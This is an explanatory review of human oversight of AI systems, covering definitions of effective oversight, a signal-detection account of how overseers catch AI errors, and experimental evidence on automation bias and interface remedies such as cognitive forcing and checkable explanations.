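# Human oversight of AI: whether it can be designed for, and what overseers must learn

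## What is human oversight, and when does it count as effective?

In human oversight of AI, a person is assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of its use. This person is called the overseer, and may also be the system's user. The problem predates AI, and researchers have studied for decades how people supervise automatic machinery in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories. It has become more important because governments and companies now treat the overseer as a safeguard, sometimes the last one, against AI systems whose workings are hard to inspect. The European Union's AI Act legally requires oversight of high-risk systems.

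Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to read CT scans of the head. The tool marks suspect regions and gives each scan a probability of haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). A radiologist then views the marked images and signs a report. If the tool gives a low probability to a scan that contains a small bleed, the radiologist may still spot the blood and report it. This is an override, an overseer's decision to reject, change or stop an AI system's output. But late in a long shift, the radiologist may see the low score, look less carefully than usual and sign the scan off as normal. The hospital had an overseer in both cases, but the patient was safer only when the radiologist overrode the tool. In a briefing on automated decision-making, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that putting a person into the process does not by itself produce better outcomes.

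### Monitoring and intervening

The radiologist's case comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a week-long research seminar in 2025. The framework defines oversight as monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means observing the system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervention means acting on the results of that monitoring, which can include overriding an output, flagging a case, passing a decision upwards, halting a process or having the system retrained. An organisation must also deliberately assign someone to the role, so a colleague who happens to notice an odd result does not count as an overseer.

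It is sometimes unclear who the overseer is. Gaube and colleagues count a diabetic patient with an automated insulin pump as an overseer, since the patient watches the glucose readings and has the authority to suspend the device. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, does not count a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot as an overseer. The overseer would be someone else, perhaps in a control room, who follows the conversation and can step in.

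Most discussion of oversight has the radiologist's situation in mind: one person, one output, a decision before harm occurs. This is real-time oversight. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs over days or weeks, and its interventions change the system, or the work around it, for future cases. In the hospital, a clinical safety officer might see that radiologists keep correcting the tool on scans from one machine, and a clinical lead might then suspend its use for those patients. (Gaube and colleagues add a compliance layer, in which officers or regulators enforce legal and contractual obligations.)

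Some failures are nearly impossible to notice as they happen. In one of the framework's examples, a system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. Its transcriptions get worse when the audio is poor, and even worse when the applicant's first language is not English, which can lower those applicants' scores. A hiring manager who reads one low score sees an unimpressive candidate, but a technician can find the fault by comparing scores between groups of applicants. The technician cannot tell whether a particular person deserved an interview, so the framework has the two report to each other.

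*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight more narrowly, as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. It treats monitoring of system performance as a separate duty that the same person might also hold. The wider definition seems more useful for anyone organising the work, because the interview example shows a risk that checking single outputs would not remove, however carefully it was done.

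### Four conditions on the overseer

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, so overseers can fail for different reasons.

An overseer has causal power if something they can do would change the system or its effects. They lack it if the stop button is broken or if the organisation routinely ignores their objections. Sterz and colleagues call such ineffective options pseudo-options. An option that has serious drawbacks is still real. For example, a worker who can stop a robot only by stopping the whole production line has causal power.

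Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. An overseer lacks it when a warning leaves only a few seconds to understand what is going on, and can lack it even with plenty of time. For example, a judge who sees a high reoffending score before thinking about the defendant tends to notice the facts that fit the score, and so ends up with a lopsided view of the evidence. Psychologists call this effect anchoring.

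Self-control means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Someone badly short of sleep may lack it. Sterz and colleagues also describe a person who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job where so little happens that any normal mind would wander. Telling this person to concentrate will not solve the problem, because the job itself causes it.

An overseer has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. The clearest failure is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overturns its high rankings of applicants of colour. That overseer has working controls, a good understanding of the system and full control of their actions, and uses them to do harm. Milder cases are probably more common, such as a manager who lets a doubtful output pass to avoid writing the report required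 after every override.

For Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. They therefore equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this view, a hospital that gives its radiologists too little time to look at the images weakens the case for blaming them when a bad reading gets through. Gaube and colleagues likewise worry that overseers end up as scapegoats for failures that designers or managers caused.

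The four conditions are useful for diagnosing problems with oversight but less useful for deciding whether it has succeeded, because the definitions of all but self-control depend on the word "sufficient" or "fitting". Sterz and colleagues kept these terms vague on purpose, since a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different degrees of knowledge and control. They don't specify how much is enough in a given setting, so one has to look at results to determine that.

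### Three aims, and two tests of success

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results, considering it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three ways to achieve this, from least to most difficult.

Handover is the least demanding form of oversight. The person takes over when the system breaks down or reaches the limit of what it can do, as when a self-driving car calls a remote operator about a blocked road. The operator still needs to understand the situation quickly enough to take control safely, but does not have to detect the problem, provided that the car detects it.

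In error detection, the overseer doesn't get that help. The AI system delivers a wrong output just as it would a correct one, and the overseer has to notice the error and decide whether to override the output. Success depends on how detectable the error is, how able the overseer is to spot it, and whether a remedy exists.

The most ambitious aim is synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. It requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, often enough to produce that gain. An overseer who catches many errors but also wrongly rejects many good outputs has not achieved synergy.

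The best-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or the lack of one, instead of checking other evidence. Acting on wrong automated advice is an error of commission, as when a tool marks a harmless calcification as a bleed and the radiologist reports a bleed. If the radiologist misses a real bleed because the tool marked nothing, that is an error of omission. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that the AI Act uses the term slightly differently, to mean overtrust in AI outputs, which is an attitude, whereas the psychological term describes how people use the evidence in front of them.

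Sterz and colleagues point out that automation bias is most likely with systems that perform well, because it is then rational for a busy person to attend to something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, this inattention becomes a habit, which psychologists have called learned carelessness. People with too little trust in a system, or too much confidence in themselves, make the opposite mistake and override accurate outputs.

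Whether oversight has worked depends on what it is compared with. One test is whether the person and the AI together beat the AI alone. If they do not, the overseer adds cost, and the organisation might have had fewer errors by letting the system run alone. The other test is whether the pair does at least as well as the person would have done without AI. If a hospital's AI tool fails this test, patients were better off before the hospital bought it. The harder test is the comparison with whichever is more accurate alone, the person or the AI. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" to mean that the pair outperforms both.

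### Monitoring as signal detection

Both tests depend on how well an overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Psychologists have a standard way to measure this, called signal detection theory, which deals with yes-or-no judgements on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded or an X-ray shows disease. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers. The "signal" is an error by the AI, and the overseer judges whether each output is wrong. They extend this to unfair outputs, but somebody must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one there is no fact about which outputs were errors.

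Two rates describe the overseer's performance. The detection rate, $H$, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer overrides. The false override rate, $F$, is the share of the system's correct outputs that the overseer overrides. Neither rate means much without the other, since an overseer who overrides every output has a detection rate of 100 percent. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) makes the same point about memory research. If a test shows only faces from an earlier list, a person who answers "yes" to every face gets a perfect score but may remember none of them. Wixted describes testing with only one sort of item as a surprisingly common mistake. A trial that showed radiologists only faulty AI readings would make the same mistake.

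The theory explains the two rates by two quantities, sensitivity and threshold. Each output gives the overseer a weak or strong impression that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the ranges overlap, because some errors look plausible and some correct outputs look strange. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions for wrong and correct outputs. It reflects how good the evidence is and how well the overseer reads it. The threshold is how strong the impression must be before the overseer overrides the output. An overseer who hates contradicting the tool sets a high threshold and misses errors, while a suspicious one wrongly overrides correct outputs because the threshold is low.

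In the simplest version of the theory both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Let $z(p)$ convert a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ about −1. Then sensitivity, written $d'$, and the threshold, written $c$, are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

A $d'$ of zero means that the overseer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. A positive $c$ means that the overseer is reluctant to override, and a negative $c$ means that the overseer does so readily.

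Wixted's example shows why the separation matters. One person has a hit rate of 84 percent and a false alarm rate of 16 percent, and another has rates of 98 and 50 percent. They are about equally good at telling the items apart, since $d'$ is 2.0 for the first and, by the formula, about 2.05 for the second. But the second says "yes" more readily ($c$ is about −1.0, compared with 0 for the first), and so gets only 74 percent right, averaged over both kinds of item, while the first gets 84 percent right.

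If a hospital warns its radiologists that the AI makes mistakes, and they then catch more of them, they may have become better at spotting errors or just more willing to override the AI. Only the false override rate, which measures how often they override the AI when it is right, can distinguish the two. Automation bias can also affect either the threshold or sensitivity. A radiologist with a high threshold sees the problem but wants overwhelming evidence before contradicting the tool, while one with low sensitivity has stopped examining the images properly and has little evidence to go on.

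Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection, and break it into steps that can fail separately. The overseer has to have access to the relevant cues in time, notice them, and interpret them correctly. A missing confidence score, a cluttered screen and a poor grasp of the system's weak points would all produce the same low $d'$, though they need different fixes.

### When an overseer lowers the number of errors

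How good do $H$ and $F$ have to be? For yes-or-no outputs the answer takes a few lines. Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. The overseer overrides a share $H$ of these, and since there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one makes it right. Errors amounting to $e(1-H)$ survive. The remaining $1-e$ of the outputs were correct, and the overseer turns a share $F$ of them into errors, which adds $(1-e)F$. The final error rate is

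$$e(1-H) + (1-e)F.$$

Oversight helps if this is smaller than $e$. Subtracting $e$ from both sides leaves $(1-e)F < eH$, or

$$\frac{F}{H} < \frac{e}{1-e}.$$

The right-hand side is the odds that an output is wrong. When errors are rare, most outputs are correct, so even a small tendency to override correct outputs does a lot of damage.

The following example is the author's own calculation, using invented rates. An overseer with a detection rate of 80 percent and a false override rate of 10 percent reviews 1,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong in 5 percent of cases, then 1,000 from an AI that is wrong in 20 percent.

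| | AI wrong in 5% of cases | AI wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 200 |
| Errors the overseer corrects | 40 | 160 |
| Errors the overseer misses | 10 | 40 |
| Correct outputs the overseer spoils | 95 | 80 |
| Errors after review | 105 | 120 |

The overseer reduces errors by 80 per 1,000 cases with the weaker AI, but the same person, working just as well, increases them from 50 to 105 with the better one. To reduce the better AI's total errors, an overseer who catches 80 percent of them would have to keep the false override rate under about 4.2 percent. If the AI were wrong in only 1 percent of cases, the limit would be about 0.8 percent.

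The pair that makes 105 errors does worse than the AI alone, but it may still do better than the person alone. If the same person would have got 120 of the 1,000 cases wrong without help, the hospital is better off than it was before it had the tool.

This overseer can still help with the better AI, but overrides it too readily. Rates of 80 and 10 percent correspond to a sensitivity ($d'$) of about 2.1. If the simple bell-curve model holds, an overseer with that sensitivity would minimise errors by setting a much higher threshold for overriding. The overseer would then catch only about 37 percent of the AI's errors but spoil fewer than 1 percent of its correct outputs, and total errors would fall from 50 to about 38. A high detection rate is therefore the wrong target when a system is already accurate and all errors count the same. The gain is still modest, and a larger one would require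 better evidence or an overseer who is better at telling errors from correct outputs.

The formula often overestimates how well oversight works in real tasks. When more than two answers are possible, an overseer can rightly reject the AI's diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one, so some detected errors are not corrected.

Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose that the 1,000 outputs in the 5 percent example are scans that the tool marked as clear, so that its 50 errors are missed bleeds. When the radiologist wrongly overrides a correct output, the result is a false alarm, and the patient has an unnecessary second look or further scan. If a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the limit on $F/H$ rises tenfold, and the false override rate can reach about 42 percent before review does more harm than good. Counting a false alarm as one unit of harm, the tool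 alone causes 500 units. The overseer who "doubled the errors" reduces that to 195, from 10 missed bleeds and 95 false alarms. If false alarms are worse than missed bleeds, as they might be if each led to surgery, the limit falls in the same proportion. The ratio is a value judgement and cannot be derived from the data. Wixted notes that instructions and incentives influence a person's threshold but that the person finally sets it, so a hospital that never states how it weighs the two mistakes leaves each radiologist to decide alone.

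## How often do people catch an AI system's errors?

In experiments, people catch between about a fifth and about four fifths of the wrong AI outputs they see. The rate depends heavily on the kind of error and the person's experience, and when it is high, people often override many correct outputs too. Studies that compare final accuracy find that people are usually more accurate with an AI system than without one, but less accurate than the better of the two, person or AI, would have been alone.

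### People and AI together, compared with either alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' $g$, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a $g$ of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

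On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI ($g = -0.23$, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation that cared only about the measured score would therefore have done better to use only the better of the two. The gain over people alone may be somewhat exaggerated, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies that report such a gain. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

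The result depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the pair did better than either alone ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI was more accurate, the pair did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). One set of experiments shows both patterns with the same interface and the same pool of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 69 percent. In classifying photographs of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the pair 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. This hypothesis fits these results, and it is bad news for oversight because organisations tend to adopt AI for tasks that it does better than their staff.

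Results differ greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. It also weights all mistakes equally, although Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person who prevents rare but very serious errors may be worth keeping alongside a more accurate AI. Measuring how many errors people catch requires experiments that record what they did when the AI was wrong.

### When the aid is wrong

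*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, but the researchers had made the ratings up. The first ten were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

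When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated about 20 percent correctly, moderately experienced ones about 25 percent and very experienced ones about 45 percent. These figures slightly understate how often the radiologists overrode a wrong suggestion, because the scale has several categories and a radiologist could reject the suggested category but choose another wrong one. The figures also don't show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway, because they compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading.

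Newer reader studies have mostly found the same. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a radiology news report, describes an experiment in which the share of cancers that the median radiologist found fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI failed to flag them. Eye tracking may help explain these errors of omission, since the radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time. At least some of them had gathered less evidence, rather than seeing the tumour and deferring to the AI, and this lowers sensitivity as well as the willingness to override.

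False alarms mislead people too. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test with nine readers and 20 scans of the brain's blood vessels, some with harmless features that the AI had marked as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called 63 percent of these falsely marked scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23 percent with it. Very experienced readers called 63 percent unremarkable in both cases. Each percentage rests on just 30 readings, so the very experienced readers' unchanged result may be luck, but Dratsch and colleagues also found that experienced readers were less affected.

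How much of this is automation bias depends on how it is measured. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI aids in pathology, describes a strict measure that counts only cases where a person was right at first and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a paper on a simulation with trainee radiologists, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This looser measure also includes trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

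The two counts can differ widely. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 endoscopists judge videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can turn into cancer, with and without a real AI system. Their table of decisions covers 154 readings in which the AI was wrong. The endoscopists ended up with the wrong diagnosis in 99 of these, so the looser rule gives up to 99 cases of automation bias. The strict measure gives 20, because in the other 79 the endoscopist had also been wrong without the AI.

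The detection rate was therefore low (55 of 154, or 36 percent), but the AI caused only a small part of the problem. Without its advice, the same endoscopists were right in 70 of the 154 readings, or 45 percent. In the readings where the AI was right, they had been right without it 73 percent of the time. The AI tended to fail on videos that people also found hard, which limits how many of its errors even a watchful overseer could catch. Wrong suggestions that researchers invent may not follow this pattern, since researchers can attach them to easy cases.

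### When a correction takes extra work

An overseer who notices a problem still has to act on it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether people override an AI less when doing so takes more work. They recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. As in the mammography experiment, no real AI produced the figures.

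Participants in one half of the experiment only had to mark a figure as wrong. Those in the other half also had to find and type in the right figure. The second group overrode the AI less often and missed more of its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed scientific assessment of AI risks, cites this result as evidence of automation bias.

The full result is less alarming than the part cited. Participants who had to type a correction overrode fewer correct figures as well as fewer wrong ones. Overall they handled 68 percent of the figures properly, against 66 percent in the other group, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to override figures, but no worse at telling wrong ones from right ones. The extra work would do harm where missing an error is much worse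 than raising a false alarm, which is probably true for a radiologist who has to write a justification for every disagreement with the tool.

The kind of error affected detection far more than the workload did. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. One table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know two different ways of accounting for electricity. Only 21 percent of participants accepted it, a false override rate of 79 percent.

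About half of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week or more earlier. Among them, sceptics caught more errors than those who liked AI. Sceptics also overrode more correct figures, but were still more accurate overall. Accuracy was scored on the last seven tables, where four of the AI's seven figures were wrong. Scepticism helps when the AI is wrong that often, but it could easily do net harm with a more accurate AI, so this result does not show that organisations should hire sceptics.

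### Why reliable aids are hard to oversee

People have trouble telling an AI system's accurate outputs from its inaccurate ones, particularly as systems improve, according to *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind. The article also says that human involvement tends to lower the accuracy of an AI that outperforms the human. Its example is a tool that diagnoses 90 percent of patients correctly, overseen by doctors who diagnose 80 percent correctly. The article draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey about why highly reliable decision aids often lead to disappointing performance.

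Some arithmetic shows how hard that doctor's task is. Suppose the diagnosis is yes or no, and the doctor and the tool err independently. Among 1,000 patients, the doctor would be right and the tool wrong in 80 cases, and the tool would be right and the doctor wrong in 180. The doctor can't see which group any of these 260 patients belongs to. Always accepting the tool's answer yields 900 correct diagnoses, compared with 800 if the doctor always overrules it when they disagree. To do better than the tool alone, the doctor must overrule it in the first group at more than 2.25 times the rate in the second. That requires some sign that distinguishes the two groups, which a vague sense of doubt doesn't provide.

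The endoscopists had hardly any such sign. They kept to their own diagnosis in 71 percent of cases (50 of 70) when they had been right unaided and the AI was wrong, and in 64 percent (154 of 240) when they had been wrong and the AI was right. They corrected 55 of the AI's errors but rejected its correct diagnosis 165 times. By Roser and colleagues' counts, the endoscopists were right in about 69 percent of readings alone and 74 percent with the AI, while the AI by itself was right in 85 percent. In interviews, they often could not explain why they had disregarded the AI, except to say that it "did not feel right".

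Rejecting good advice may be a more common error than automation bias, which gets more attention. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, made an identification and then saw AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a more extreme example of people failing to benefit from AI. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases and physicians without it scored 74 percent, while the model alone scored 92 percent.

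Rare errors also make the opposite mistake, accepting wrong outputs, more likely. Suppose it takes two minutes to check an output properly and the AI is wrong in one case out of a hundred. An overseer who catches every error then needs an average of 200 minutes of checking to find each one, and nearly all of that time appears to achieve nothing. This encourages learned carelessness, especially if overseers never hear about the errors they miss. When errors are rare, people who keep checking can also start to need stronger evidence before they call something an error, so they let plausible-looking errors pass. An overseer can therefore accept too much in routine cases and still trust their own opinion too much when they disagree with the AI.

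Short experiments are poorly suited to testing whether people become careless with a reliable AI system. Beck and colleagues varied whether the first three AI figures were all correct or all wrong, and it made no difference to how people handled the next seven. But the whole task took about nine minutes, which is too short for anyone to become careless in the way a radiologist might after a year with a tool that is nearly always right.

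### Do the findings apply to experts at work?

The strongest reason for doubt is that many of the participants were doing unfamiliar work for small payments. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared experiments on AI systems that give reasons for their outputs. Nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to make judgments such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more had experts, such as medical students, do something outside their usual work. The four studies that found no appreciable bias all had experts do a task from their own job, and other studies that did this found much weaker bias. Ziadeh and Knoche infer that much of the reported bias comes from people who have no reason to check carefully.

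The inference is plausible, but it rests on a small comparison, and the subgroups of positive studies add up to ten, not nine. Most of the studies that found automation bias also asked participants to predict the future, which is harder than judging the present, so the task could explain part of the difference. Counting positive and negative studies also ignores their size, and a study with only a few specialists can easily miss a real effect.

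Other evidence is mixed. The West Point cadets showed automation bias at a rate of 3.9 percent, less than half the public's 9.0 percent, though they were still reluctant to take correct advice. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that the type of participant made no significant difference to how a human-AI pair performed compared with the better of the two alone. Some of the radiologists and endoscopists in the reader studies were badly misled even though they were looking at the kind of images they interpret for a living, so lack of expertise or interest cannot explain the whole problem.

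Crowd workers may not be as careless as their reputation suggests. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, and participants took longer over the tables than the researchers had expected. They did worst on the items that required specialist knowledge. This suggests that studies using crowd workers overstate how often people miss AI errors mainly where an expert would know something the workers don't. There is little research to check this against. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, of which 20 tested novices and seven used a simulated AI.

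The effect of low stakes is harder to assess. A radiologist in an experiment knows that no patient will suffer and may take less care than usual, but also has no waiting list or interruptions. The best evidence from actual practice comes from a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews. Radiologists who read with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard reading by two radiologists. False alarms did not increase, and the reading workload fell by 44 percent. Nor did more cancers surface between screening rounds, as would be expected if vigilance had dropped. This is strong evidence that specialists with AI can do better than specialists without it. But the trial compared two ways of running a screening programme, and the published results that Sánchez describes do not include the share of the AI's errors that the radiologists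 caught.

Artificial error rates probably bias the experiments in two ways. They inflate the total damage, because an aid that is wrong in 30 percent of cases, as in the mammography experiment, can mislead people far more often than one that is wrong in 3 percent. They may also inflate the overseer's detection rate, since people who keep running into errors have good reason to stay suspicious. The mix of cases has a similar effect. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists one cancer for every healthy case, whereas the Swedish trial's standard readings found cancer in about one in 200 women. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the images is much less likely to grow careless than one who may read for a whole day without finding any.

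## Which features of the interface and workflow help people catch errors?

Most design remedies try either to make people think harder about an output or to make the output easier to check. In experiments so far, making outputs easier to check has worked better. Requiring people to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's helped lay people in an early study but did not help doctors in a later one. Explanations reduce missed errors only when they let people see quickly that the output is wrong. Confidence scores and alerts can direct attention to doubtful cases, but they don't protect against errors the system makes with high confidence.

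### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer first tend to anchor on it, like the judge who saw a reoffending score before thinking about the defendant. Cognitive forcing is a workflow that makes people think for themselves, for example by having them judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Having formed a view, they should notice when the AI's answer conflicts with it and want to know why. Medicine used similar methods before AI, such as checklists, a pause before settling on a diagnosis, and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative.

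*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported the best-known early success. Its 199 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong because it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Depending on the cognitive forcing design, participants saw the suggestion only after making their own choice (which they could then revise), waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

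When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants rejected its choice 36 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 52 percent of the time with cognitive forcing. They often chose another wrong answer instead, but the share of right answers still rose from 8 to 27 percent. People who worked without AI got 49 percent of the same questions right, so wrong suggestions made people much less accurate even with cognitive forcing.

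Across all the questions, participants picked the right ingredient about as often with cognitive forcing (57 percent) as without it (56 percent). Since three quarters of the suggestions were correct, these averages imply that the false override rate rose from about 28 to about 33 percent, which roughly offset the gain from detecting more wrong suggestions. The detection rate rose by more than the false override rate, so participants may have become slightly better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones, as well as more willing to reject suggestions.

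Cognitive forcing was also less popular. Participants found it more complex, and those who most liked and trusted the system they used tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among them, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 percent, compared with a rise from 3 to 6 percent among the others, which could be chance.

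### Doctors and a failing AI system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing in a preregistered experiment on 48 people with medical training, whom they describe as physicians. Participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the verdict and could replay the recording and change their answer.

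The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. But they had edited its verdicts so that it was right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong.

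Participants' accuracy fell as the AI became less reliable, from 81.5 percent in the first block to 58.3 percent in the last. The unaided accuracy of the group that judged first did not change significantly, so the recordings had not become harder. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone would have. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people without it. Participants and the AI together therefore failed one of the two tests of successful oversight in every block.

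Judging before seeing the AI's verdict did not help people catch errors. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so accuracy equaled the detection rate. Accuracy was 52.1 percent for those who judged first and 64.6 percent for those who saw the AI's verdict first, the opposite of what Schlicker and colleagues had predicted. The pattern over the four blocks differed significantly between the groups ($p = 0.037$), but individual scores varied widely, and a simple comparison of the two averages in the last block gives a $p$ of about 0.09. The experiment is better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm.

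Only six of the 48 participants (12.5 percent) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5 percent said they had noticed a decline. Participants trusted the AI less as it got worse, but they also lost confidence in themselves. Those who judged first became less sure of their initial answers, although these were about as accurate as before.

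Cognitive forcing can prevent anchoring, but it cannot stop people from abandoning an independent view they have already formed. Given what the participants believed about the AI, abandoning their view was often reasonable, as it is for a doctor who disagrees with a more accurate diagnostic tool. Deferring to the AI is a good policy until its accuracy drops, and the screen gave no direct sign that it had dropped until the mismatched pictures in the last block. A running count of disagreements, which Schlicker and colleagues did not test, might have helped because the AI contradicted every correct answer in that block.

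The experiment has several limits. Final-year medical students made up 37.5 percent of the participants, though experience did not affect the results. The blocks always came in the same order, and reliability fell to zero within one session, which is more sudden than many real malfunctions. The falling reliability and the mismatched pictures coincided in the last block, so their effects cannot be separated. Participants also could not examine a patient or see other clinical information, which might have given them firmer grounds to override the AI.

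That last point may help explain why cognitive forcing worked better with the meals, since thinking harder is more useful when it turns up something definite. Anyone who looked at the plate could see an ingredient that was missing from the AI's list, but a doctor who heard a faint murmur had only that impression to weigh against a system said to be 96 percent accurate.

Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the few remedies that improved appropriate reliance in the experiments they reviewed. But in 20 of those 22 experiments, participants made a decision before seeing the AI's advice, mainly because researchers need a first answer to measure whether people change their minds. Much of the over-reliance in this literature therefore occurred even though people had first made their own decision.

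A workflow called evaluative AI gives people evidence for and against the options and leaves them to weigh it. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), participants could choose which evidence to see. The design did not improve their decisions, and they engaged with the evidence only superficially. An earlier experiment by Le and colleagues, which showed some evidence by default, produced more encouraging results.

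### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, note that the cognitive forcing in Buçinca's experiment also lowered reliance on correct advice. They argue that many people will just accept an AI's answer if checking its explanation takes as much work as doing the task. Checking becomes worthwhile when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

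They tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and a suggested exit from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by tracing the route. Highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small and medium-sized mazes, but in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer of them.

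Whether an explanation helped depended on its form. Written directions for the same route ("left, up, right, up") worked no better than the suggestion alone, because people had to trace them through the maze step by step. In another version, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. That was a small exploratory test, and it has limited use as a model for real systems because software that can tell where an answer goes wrong could often correct the answer itself.

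Vasconcelos and colleagues mainly measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions, not how often they rejected correct ones. But overall accuracy also rose in the largest mazes, so if people did reject more correct suggestions there, this did not cancel the gain. A complete route should in principle protect against both mistakes, because a line that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right.

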